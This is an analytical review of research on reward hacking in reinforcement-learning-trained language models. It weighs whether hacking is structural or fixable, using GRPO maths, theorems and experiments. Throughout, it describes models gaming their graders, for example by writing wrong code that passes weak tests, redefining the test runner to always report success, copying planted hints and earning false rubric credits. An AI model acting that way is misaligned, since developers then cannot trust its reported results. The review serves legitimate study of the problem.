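# Experiments that could separate structural from fixable accounts of reward hacking

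## What is reward hacking, and what do the two accounts say about it?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning. In this training method, a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score only approximates what the developers want, and reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but makes the system worse at the intended job. Older examples come from games and robotics. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Large language models now learn mathematics, programming and the use of software tools by reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about why they hack rewards in these areas. On the structural account, hacking follows from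 optimising against any imperfect score and returns as training grows. On the fixable account, it comes from particular faults that engineers can feasibly repair.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

Suppose a language model has to write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. Its reward depends on three unit tests, which run the function on the lists (3, 9, 4), (1, 2) and (7) and compare each output with the correct answer. The model writes a loop that starts with a best value of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The program passes all three tests and earns full reward, but it is wrong because it returns 0 for the list (−5, −2), where the largest number is −2.

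This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The policy is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The grader, which many papers call a "verifier", is whatever turns a rollout into reward. Here it is three tests, but it can also be an answer checker or a second language model acting as judge. An environment is a task together with its workspace, tools and grader. A false positive is a wrong or illegitimate response that the grader accepts, such as the wrong program here. A hole is a fault that lets false positives through, such as the missing test for negative numbers. A hole is reachable if the policy can find it in training.

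Reward alone does not expose a false positive, because a wrong program that passes the tests scores 1, just as a correct one does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even the complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts cannot distinguish a run that contains hacks from one that contains none. Researchers therefore need a gold measure, a more trustworthy check of correctness that training never uses as reward. With it they can compute the hack rate (the share of all rollouts that earn reward but fail the gold measure) and the hack share (the share of rewarded rollouts that fail it). If 50 of 100 rollouts pass the tests and 10 of those 50 fail the gold measure, the hack rate is 10% and the hack share is 20%. Both figures count every accepted error, from an ordinary bug like the one above to a program that tampers with the tests.

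The example is invented, but its proportions come from a real training set. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small coding models on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with about three tests per task, and rechecked the rewarded programs with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The larger suite is a usable but fallible gold measure. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs from one model's runs that failed the larger suite, and could confirm only about 48% as wrong. Many of the other failures came from the checking itself, for instance from extra tests that rejected correct programs or used inputs the task ruled out.

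### Outcome-based training and GRPO

Outcome-based training bases the reward on the grader's score for the final result and ignores the steps that led to it. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning. One round of training runs as follows.

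1. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same task. Zhang used groups of 8, and DeepSeekMath groups of 64.
2. The grader gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group: A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. An update raises the probability of the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

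GRPO limits each update by clipping the change it credits to any one token (a word or word fragment). It can also add a penalty that holds the policy close to a reference model, but many implementations, including Zhang's, omit this penalty.

Outcome-based training gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it cannot single out a bad line. In the example, the faulty line that sets the starting value to 0 receives the same advantage as the sound loop below it. DeepSeekMath also describes process supervision, which scores each reasoning step separately and could in principle single out the faulty line.

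In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts for the largest-number task, six programs crash or return the wrong answer on at least one test, and score 0. The other two start their loop from 0, pass, and score 1. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. None of the eight programs is correct, so all the positive signal goes to wrong code, and the policy becomes slightly more likely to start from 0 on the next attempt. The hack rate in this group is 25% and the hack share is 100%.

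If the grader had a fourth test with negative numbers, all eight programs would score 0. Each reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations. The better grader no longer reinforces the wrong program, but it doesn't supply a correct one. If the grader instead kept its three tests and two of the six failing programs were replaced with correct ones, four programs would pass. The mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, so the correct and wrong programs that pass would all get an advantage of +1. The hack rate would still be 25%, but the hack share would drop to 50%.

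Groups whose only passing programs are wrong are not rare. Zhang looked at groups in which at least one program passed the original MBPP tests. For the three models, every passing program failed the larger suite in 11.9%, 13.7% and 13.9% of these groups. The larger suite sometimes rejects good code, so the share of groups that reinforced only real bugs is probably lower. If a grader flips verdicts at random, its mistakes largely cancel over many rollouts, but a weak test suite rewards the same wrong program every time it appears.

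### Inaccurate graders and hacked graders

A grader with false positives is inaccurate. Reward hacking is something further: optimisation uses the inaccuracy, so that the proxy reward (the score in training) rises while true performance falls. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J_proxy and J_true for the average scores of a policy under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

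J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. If it earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can thus be harmless when the robot follows a fixed plan. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may act at random, reversals exist for every pair of rewards except trivial ones.

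The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative because it makes no assumption about the path optimisation takes. Whether a given run hacks its grader therefore has to be measured.

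The hack rate can rise even as the model produces more correct solutions. The share of rollouts that are both accepted and correct equals the pass rate times one minus the hack share. Suppose a run begins with a pass rate of 50% and a hack share of 10%, so that 45% of rollouts are accepted and correct. After training, the pass rate is 60% and the hack share is 20%. The hack rate (pass rate times hack share) has risen from 5% to 12%, but the model has still improved, because 48% of rollouts are now accepted and correct. If the hack share had reached 30%, that figure would have fallen to 42%, which would be reward hacking in the strict sense. Zhang's runs on the weak MBPP tests are an example of the milder case, because performance on tasks outside the training set rose despite the false positives. A rising hack rate is therefore a warning sign, but concluding that performance fell requires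 checking correctness.

Definitions of reward hacking differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a run as reward hacking when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy did. In its traffic simulation, autonomous cars raise average speed by blocking motorway on-ramps, and the result is worse than typical human driving. The choice of definition matters for the common pattern in which true performance rises and then declines. A model that goes from 45% correct to 60% and then falls to 50% got worse in the second half of training against its grader, but it would not count under the base-policy definition because it is still better than when it started.

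### The structural account

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the structural case most bluntly, calling reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They argue that good work has many dimensions and that any evaluation covers only some of the ones that matter, so a model with limited effort will shift it towards the dimensions that earn reward. Economists have long described the same effect in employment contracts, where staff neglect the duties that nobody measures. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A grader compresses a complex aim into a single score, so very different behaviours get the same score, and strong optimisation finds the ones that take the least effort. They regard ad-hoc patches as insufficient.

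The weak version of this account holds that some distortion remains whatever grader is used. Wang and Huang's main theorem supports a claim like this, under their assumptions. It measures distortion against an ideal model that divides its effort perfectly, so a real model could improve on every dimension during training and still count as distorted. The theorem doesn't imply that a hack rate of 1% must rise to 10%.

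The strong version holds that no affordable hardening keeps up with training. Hardening means repairing graders and environments so that known exploits stop earning reward. A policy tries more things the longer it trains, and tools give it more to try. Wang and Huang argue that for tool-using systems, the fraction of quality that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero as the number of tools grows, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number. Their argument therefore depends heavily on an assumption about budgets.

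### The fixable account

The weak version of the fixable account holds that engineers can remove any given hack. Its defenders can argue that each hack has an identifiable cause, such as a missing test for negative numbers or a test-running function that the model can overwrite. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an example from coding tasks. During reinforcement learning, a model began to define its own version of the function that runs the tests, one that always reports success. Under one prompt, 49.8% of its responses combined this trick with an incorrect solution. An added training penalty cut that figure to almost zero and kept most of the accuracy gained in training. A cruder, heavier penalty for departing from the original model also suppressed the hack, but accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the original model's. The successful penalty changed how the model learned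 and left the grader unchanged, so the result shows that developers can suppress a known hack, but not that they can harden every grader.

The strong version of the fixable account holds that developers can keep the total hack rate negligible at a cost that grows no faster than the cost of training. The best argument for it is that although any grader may have endlessly many flaws, each does damage only as often as the policy exploits it. Once engineers have fixed the flaws it exploits most often, writing a correct program may be the easiest remaining way to earn reward.

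### Where the accounts conflict

The two weak versions are compatible, as the largest-number task shows. Adding a test with the list (−5, −2) stops the program that starts from 0 from earning reward. A program that starts from −1,000 passes all four tests but still fails on a list whose numbers are all below −1,000. Another test removes that hack, but a program that starts from −1,000,000 still passes. Each repair works, yet some wrong program will always pass any finite set of tests.

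Wang and Huang compare the history of fixes to "whack-a-mole", with new forms of gaming after each patch. Both accounts allow for this kind of displacement, so observing it does little to decide between them. They differ on the trend. If each new hack is harder to reach than the last, as a loop that starts from −1,000,000 plausibly is, the hack rate falls towards zero after a modest number of repairs. If continued training makes new hacks reachable as fast as engineers fix old ones, the hack rate does not fall towards zero.

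The strong versions of the two accounts can be stated in terms of the hardening requirement, which is the hardening effort needed to keep the hack rate under a stated limit, say 1%, at a given level of RL compute (the amount of reinforcement learning applied). The strong fixable claim is that this requirement grows no faster than the cost of training. The strong structural claim is that either it grows faster, until no developer can afford it, or no amount of hardening is enough beyond some level of compute. The two claims can't both be true of the same tasks over the same range of training, but they could hold in different cases. For example, sorting a list has an exact specification while essay writing has none, so there may be no single answer for all of reinforcement learning. An intermediate case is also possible, in which the requirement outgrows the cost of training so slowly that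 developers can still afford it at any scale they plan to reach.

### Why reasoning models made the dispute pressing

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering owe much of their ability to outcome-based training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run, which rewarded final answers to mathematical, coding and logical problems and placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. Accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At that scale, a flaw in the reward that the policy exploits only once in 100,000 attempts would be exploited about fifty times, and each time the exploit could be reinforced.

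Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a program that checks only final answers passes a lucky guess or an invented derivation as readily as sound reasoning, although automated checks had been thought to resist hacking because they are objective and programmatic. DeepSeek used fixed rules for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack learned reward models in large-scale training. For general instructions it did use learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and it warned that more steps might lead to hacking. For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, it trained on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Because DeepSeek limited both the type of grader and the length of training, one cannot tell from the released model which precaution limited hacking.

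Wang and Huang quote Lin, a former lead of the team behind the Qwen models, who warned that better tools also "enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". For example, a model that can edit files and run commands may be able to access the grader itself.

A developer has to decide how to divide a budget between more training and better graders, and whether to extend outcome-based training to work that is hard to check. If the strong fixable claim is right, the developer can keep extending it, as long as spending on hardening the graders rises in step with training. If the strong structural claim is right, extra hardening only delays the point at which the hack rate passes the limit. The developer would then have to stop each run before that point, confine outcome-based training to tasks with nearly sound graders, or pay for information that the grader does not supply. Moya and colleagues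 tested the third option with audits, in which a trusted check reveals whether an accepted response is correct. In their language-model experiment, corrections based on audits of only some responses reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. Audits also cost money, and a developer who relies on them needs to know how many more the next, larger run will require.

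## What does each account predict when training compute or grader soundness changes?

An experiment on this dispute can vary RL compute and grader soundness, meaning how rarely the grader accepts wrong work. Running more training steps or sampling more rollouts increases compute, and hardening the grader increases soundness. The strong versions of the two accounts differ on how much soundness must change when compute does. Neither account supplies an equation for the hack rate at every combination of compute and soundness, so one has to piece the predictions together from theorems about simpler situations.

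### Wang and Huang's model of divided effort

Wang and Huang build the structural account on five axioms, which they think no researcher in the field should want to deny.

1. The quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, and N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is smaller than N.
3. The trained system responds to how it is evaluated.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.
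5. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and a fixed fraction of tool pairs adds another (for instance, whether the output of a search tool suits the program that receives it).

They then assume that the system divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. Let wᵢ be the value the developer places on dimension i, and rᵢ the weight the grader gives it. The system's effective weights are

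λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for graded dimensions, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for ungraded ones.

λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the grader, rather than the developer's real aims, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They also assume that effort on a dimension brings diminishing returns.

Their Proposition 1 compares this system with an ideal one that uses the developer's own weights. Ungraded dimensions never receive more effort than in the ideal case, and normally receive less, so the total value of the work falls. In the proof, an ungraded dimension keeps 1 − λ of its true weight while every graded dimension keeps more, so effort from a fixed budget moves towards the graded dimensions.

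Suppose a developer wants a program to be correct and readable and gives each a true weight of 1, but the grader rewards only correctness, also with a weight of 1. The effort budget is 1, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. An ideal system would spend 0.5 on each, for a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414. With λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. Under square-root returns, the best division of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, so effort splits 0.8 to 0.2. The value is then √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.342, about 5% below the ideal. With λ = 0.1, effort splits roughly 0.55 to 0.45 and the loss is about 0.14%.

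The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size, and a developer might never notice a loss of 0.14%. It establishes the direction only for ungraded dimensions. Wang and Huang also claim, as a corollary, that a graded dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. The small case is a counterexample. With λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 0.9, correctness gets about 0.78 of the effort, which is more than the ideal 0.5.

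The model also has no term for RL compute. Its budget is the effort the system spends on a task, and in the square-root case a larger budget leaves the percentage loss unchanged. The model predicts the effect of longer training only if we add the assumption that training raises λ. The survey by Wang and colleagues makes a similar assumption, which they call optimisation amplification, that stronger search pushes the policy further into the grader's blind spots. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about training and does not follow from the axioms.

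### How far the assumptions hold

Axiom 2 fails for some tasks. If the task is to output a sorted list, a short program can confirm that the items are in order and that none are missing or added, which covers everything the developer wants. Wang and Huang accept that their model does not apply where evaluation covers every dimension. They mention formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but consider full coverage unrealistic for general AI. How much this exception matters depends on how much of outcome-based training uses tasks with exact checks.

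The model also treats effort on one dimension as separate from effort on the others. In the largest-number task, each possible input list could count as a dimension, with three graded and the rest ungraded. But a correct loop handles every list, so an AI model that learns to write one for the tested lists handles the untested ones with almost no extra effort. Wang and Huang concede that such correlations weaken the distortion, but reply that some remains as long as the correlation is imperfect. They again don't specify how much, and in programming it could be small.

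Proposition 2 extends the structural argument to systems with tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools create at least 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions (91%), but only 500 of the 5,050 (10%). The proposition requires evaluation budgets to grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang expect this because connecting each new tool costs about the same, while testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time. They call quadratic growth in spending "practically unsustainable".

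Whether full coverage is unsustainable depends on the price of a check. At one dollar per automated check, full coverage of 100 tools would cost about $5,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a large training run. At $10,000 of expert time per check, it would cost about $50 million. The proposition describes what happens as the number of tools grows without limit, so a developer with 30 tools cannot use it to determine which of these situations applies.

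Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that a single judge could assess the whole result without listing its dimensions. They answer that one score provides one dimension of feedback, however complex the judge. But they confuse the number of scores with the number of things a score depends on. If the single score equalled the developer's own valuation of the work, a system that maximised it would divide its effort ideally. Such a judge may be impossible to build, but that would be because it couldn't be made accurate enough, not because it outputs one number.

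The proof of Proposition 2 also has a gap. The proposition states that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of ungraded dimensions. The proof relies on Proposition 1 to show that distortion rises as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 doesn't establish this. In the square-root case with λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 1 on each graded dimension, the loss peaks at 5.7% when the grader covers a third of the dimensions. It falls to 0.5% at 1% coverage, because such a narrow grader barely shifts the balance of effort. If the total reward weight stays constant instead, so that a few graded dimensions share all of it, the loss at 1% coverage is about 80%. Outcome-based training is probably closer to this case, since a response that passes a narrow check receives the full reward. Proposition 2 may well hold for such graders, but it needs the extra assumption that total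 reward weight stays constant.

Wang and Huang propose a test: giving the same base model more tools should make it do worse on the aspects of quality that nobody grades. This bears on Proposition 2, but it doesn't settle what longer training does, because the experiment varies the number of tools rather than RL compute.

### When is an imperfect grader safe?

According to Skalse and colleagues, whether an imperfect reward is safe to optimise depends on which policies training can reach. Suppose a programming task has three possible responses: a correct program, a hack that passes the tests, and a program that crashes. The grader scores them 1, 1 and 0, but their true values are 1, 0 and 0. Policies that always give the same response can't show a reversal, because the grader never scores a worse response above a better one.

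A single flaw that lets a hack pass is enough to make a grader hackable, because a policy that varies its responses can raise its reward while lowering its true score. If the policy writes a correct program 60% of the time and one that crashes the rest of the time, its reward and true score are both 0.60. If it shifts to 55% correct programs, 10% hacks and 35% crashes, its reward rises to 0.65 and its true score drops to 0.55.

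Skalse and colleagues prove both halves of this contrast in general form. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every true reward has an imperfect proxy that cannot be hacked and does not score every policy the same. Once the set contains every small variation around some policy, the only proxies that cannot be hacked are those that rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the rewards scores every policy the same. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such functions do not increase in exactly the same direction, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

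Considering only policies close to the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help either, because both sets still contain small variations of every kind. A language model samples its responses, so it resembles the unsafe case. However, the theorem concerns finite decision problems, and a network may not be able to make every small variation.

This supports the weak structural claim that no imperfect grader is safe under all possible optimisation. It doesn't support the strong claim, because a grader that can be hacked won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each reversal by the probability that training encounters it. A theory of the hack rate would have to include those probabilities, which depend on the training algorithm.

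### Rad and colleagues' threshold

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the algorithm directly and reach a result that favours the fixable account. They describe a grader by two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it accepts a correct response, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If p is the policy's probability of answering a given task wrongly, then in the simplest version of their model GRPO changes p at the rate

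dp/dt = −η · (TPR − FPR) / σ · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right is positive except the minus sign and possibly the difference TPR − FPR, so that difference alone decides the direction. If the grader accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, wrong responses die out. If it accepts them equally often, nothing is learned on average, and if it prefers wrong ones, they take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the favourable case as "rate, not fate": errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. By their estimate, a difference of 0.5 makes training take about twice as many steps as a perfect grader would.

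If this held for real graders, hardening them would be convenient but unnecessary, because any grader better than chance would produce a correct policy given enough RL compute.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the unit-test verdicts at random, with fixed probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved the following shares.

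| TPR − FPR | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero appears as predicted. The claim about the endpoint is still untested because the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would happen later. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, adds that with a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors also lower the final result, by an amount that depends strongly on the model.

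Random grading errors also harm training less than the repeated errors of a weak test suite. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with graders that consistently misjudged responses with a certain property. Training slowed, stalled or collapsed depending on the type of error, and the overall error rate did not predict which.

The derivation assumes that all wrong responses to a task are equally likely to pass, and it applies the threshold to each task separately, so an average over many tasks can hide violations in some of them. Suppose 95 of 100 tasks have perfect graders, and the other five have errors in the answer key that make every correct response fail and half of the wrong ones pass. The average TPR is 95% and the average FPR is 2.5%, so the difference of 0.925 looks excellent. But on the five faulty tasks the difference is −0.5, and more training makes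 the policy worse on those tasks.

### The same grader can have a rising false-positive rate

An average over the wrong responses to a single task hides just as much, and this affects what it means to keep a grader fixed. Suppose a policy attempting the largest-number task writes a correct program 20% of the time, a loop that starts from 0 8% of the time, and a program that crashes 72% of the time. The three tests accept every correct program and every loop that starts from 0. Those loops are one in ten of the wrong attempts, so the FPR is 10%.

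Training then removes the programs that crash, because they earn no reward. The only wrong programs left are loops that start from 0, and all of those pass, so the FPR rises to 100% even though the tests haven't changed.

"Fixed soundness" can mean using the same grader throughout training, with the same tests or judge, or keeping the same false-positive rate on whatever the policy currently produces. Rad and colleagues kept the false-positive rate fixed in their experiments by flipping verdicts with constant probabilities, whatever the policy wrote. They note that the rates may drift in practice and leave that case to future work.

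Experiments by Moya and colleagues show that the FPR can rise during training even when the grader is fixed. They asked a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned reward. The model first learned from examples that were 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures the grader would reject, for an FPR of about 43%. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, and the FPR had risen to about 99%.

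In this setting the grader never rejects a correct answer, so the TPR is 100% and TPR − FPR stays above zero. Wrong answers still took over, although Rad and colleagues' rule predicts that they would die out. The rule assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass, but here a copied hint always passes and other mistakes do not. Moya and colleagues planted the hint, so their experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is.

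Their theory gives the condition under which a fixed grader produces a growing hack share. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses, and let q be the hack share. The hack share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The product (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes the model prefer hacks over correct responses. It can be negative, for example when the skills needed to avoid crashes also make correct programs more likely. The term containing q is never negative and grows with the hack share, so hacking can reinforce itself. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness improved when 10% of the initially accepted responses were hacks, improved and then declined at 30%,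 and declined from the start at 50%.

Rad and colleagues' equations point the same way if one counts a hack that always passes as a successful response. Responses that pass equally often compete, and the most common one at the start eventually displaces the others. A hack that begins ahead of every correct approach would therefore win. (In theory, training that holds the policy close to its starting model preserves the proportions among accepted responses instead.)

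An experimenter who wants a constant false-positive rate has to keep comparing new rollouts with the gold measure and repairing the grader as the policy changes. Those repairs harden the grader, so holding soundness fixed this way continually changes the second variable. Testing the grader on the starting model's responses is no substitute. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a reward model that withstood attacks designed to fool it but was still hacked in reinforcement learning. For graders that compare an answer with a known solution, however, the review treats changes in soundness during training as a hypothesis with little direct evidence. Wang and Huang also conjecture that evaluation loses coverage as systems become more capable, because more complex work is harder to assess.

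### Why rare holes need long runs

A hole can also stay invisible because the policy has not yet tried it. If each rollout independently has probability h of hitting a hole, the chance of at least one hit in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If the starting policy hits a hole once per million rollouts, a run of 80 steps with 512 rollouts each (40,960 in total) has about a 4% chance of hitting it. The chance rises to about 99.5% in a run of about 5.3 million rollouts, like the one that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero (the precursor of DeepSeek-R1), and to about 99.995% in ten million.

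A small experiment that finds no hacks therefore rules out very little. At 95% confidence, zero hits in 40,960 rollouts rule out only holes that the policy hits more often than about once in 13,700 attempts.

One hack in a million rollouts adds almost nothing to the hack rate directly, but GRPO can amplify it, depending on the other rollouts in its group. If the hack is the only pass in a group of eight, its advantage is about +2.6. If six correct programs also pass, its advantage is about +0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces rare hacks most strongly on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve correctly. The effect of a single update may still fade, so discovering a hack is necessary but not sufficient for it to spread.

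The number of additional holes that longer runs expose depends on how many holes there are at each level of rarity. Suppose there are five holes that the policy hits between once in a thousand and once in ten thousand attempts, five between once in ten thousand and once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in rollouts then exposes about five more holes, so the number of repairs grows much more slowly than the number of rollouts. If each rarer band instead contains ten times as many holes as the one before, the number of repairs grows in proportion to the number of rollouts.

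If each rollout exploits at most a few holes, the number of distinct holes the policy exploits can't exceed a small multiple of the number of rollouts. The total cost of hardening can therefore outgrow the cost of training only if later repairs cost more than earlier ones, each repair forces the developer to repeat much of the run, or some holes can't be repaired. The strong structural account gives reason to expect this, since the hacks that survive many rounds of hardening may be the hardest for a checker to tell from good work.

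### The predictions for each dial

| Change | Strong fixable account | Strong structural account |
|---|---|---|
| More RL compute, same grader | The hack rate can rise while reachable holes remain open. With those repaired, it stays low. | The hack rate rises again after any affordable round of repairs, because longer training reaches further holes. |
| More hardening, same RL compute | The hack rate falls towards zero, and any new hacks are rarer than the old ones. | The hack rate falls after a repair, but displacement undoes much of the gain. |
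| More RL compute, with enough hardening to keep the hack rate under a limit | The hardening requirement grows no faster than the cost of training. | The requirement grows faster than the cost of training, or beyond some point no amount of hardening is enough. |

Training for longer against a leaky grader and tracking the hack rate can't separate the accounts, because both predict that hacking will grow when a reachable hole is left open. Suppose the three tests for the largest-number task stay the same, and the share of rollouts with loops that start from 0 rises from 8% to 30%. A defender of the structural account would say that optimisation has found the flaw in an imperfect grader, as expected. A defender of the fixable account would say that somebody forgot to test negative numbers, and that training rewarded the mistake until it became common. Both could also explain a flat rate, because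 the correct program might have been easier to learn or the run might have been too short for the model to find the hole.

Hardening the grader at a single level of compute is more informative, especially about displacement, but it has a similar weakness. Even Wang and Huang's model predicts that full coverage removes the distortion. In the two-dimension case, a grader that also rewards readability at its true weight restores the even split. If repairs bring the hack rate close to zero in a run of 40,960 rollouts, the strong structural account could still be true at ten million rollouts.

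The hardening requirement links training compute to grader soundness, and the accounts make conflicting predictions about it. Suppose hardening costs 1% as much as training today, and multiplying the cost of training by x multiplies the cost of hardening by xᵇ. If b is 1 or less, hardening never costs more than 1% as much as training as training costs rise, which is what the strong fixable account predicts. If b is 1.5, hardening costs 10% as much as training after a hundredfold rise in training costs, and as much as training after a ten-thousandfold rise. If b is 1.1, the same ten-thousandfold rise brings hardening to only about 2.5% of the cost of training. This is the intermediate case, in which the cost of hardening grows faster than the cost of training but stays affordable.

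## What happens when the grader stays the same and training continues?

The simplest experiment on reward hacking keeps the grader fixed as training continues. The experimenter trains a policy on one set of tasks with one grader, saves a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, and then scores responses from every checkpoint with a gold measure. Reward hacking in the strict sense appears when the reward keeps rising while the gold score falls.

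Researchers use "scale" for three different changes to this design: training length (the number of update steps), rollouts per task (the number of attempts the policy makes at each task within a step), and model size (the number of parameters in the policy). Increasing either of the first two adds RL compute. A larger model differs in what it can do before training begins, so a hack rate that falls with model size is no evidence that it would also fall in a longer run.

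### Where the design comes from

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the usual form of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the score from the smaller model kept rising, but the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

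In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent instead. They gave flawed rewards to agents that differed in size, training length and other aspects of capability, in simulated tasks such as traffic control. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

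Experiments from 2026 apply the same design to language models trained with GRPO. Hacking grows in some of them and levels off in others.

### Runs in which hacking grows

At the start of Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement runs, the grader accepted 69.5% of answers, and 30.5% were correct. Twenty rounds later, it accepted nearly all of them and almost none were correct, so the hack rate had risen from 39.1% to 97.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions, each of which took only 320 rollouts.

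The change was this fast largely because the preliminary training on copied hints had already made hacks more common than correct answers. A second starting model began at 49.2% hacks and 31.2% correct answers, and ended at 0.5% correct. These runs show how fast training can amplify a common hack, but not how long a model would take to find one it had never seen.

Moya and colleagues also repeated their simulations with a small neural network as the policy. Correctness again kept rising when the initial hack share was 10%, but rose and then fell when it was 30%. The 30% simulation would also have shown only a rise if it had been stopped early, so the 10% result shows only that correctness had not started to fall by the end of the simulation.

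Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that exploitation grew even though they had not planted a hack. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as stating the maximum daily dose of a drug. A language model graded each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

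The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. The panel's judgments served as the gold standard and were never used as reward.

Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the grader credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. Their "exploitation rate" is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, a 7B model's exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and then stabilised. In medicine, 14B and 32B models also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

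Unlike the hack rate, the exploitation rate covers only new credits. It can rise even while the number of new false credits falls. If a checkpoint gains 100 equally weighted credits and the panel rejects 39, the rate is 39%. If a later checkpoint gains 40 and the panel rejects 26, the rate is 65%. This could happen because the policy already meets the easy criteria and has few honest gains left.

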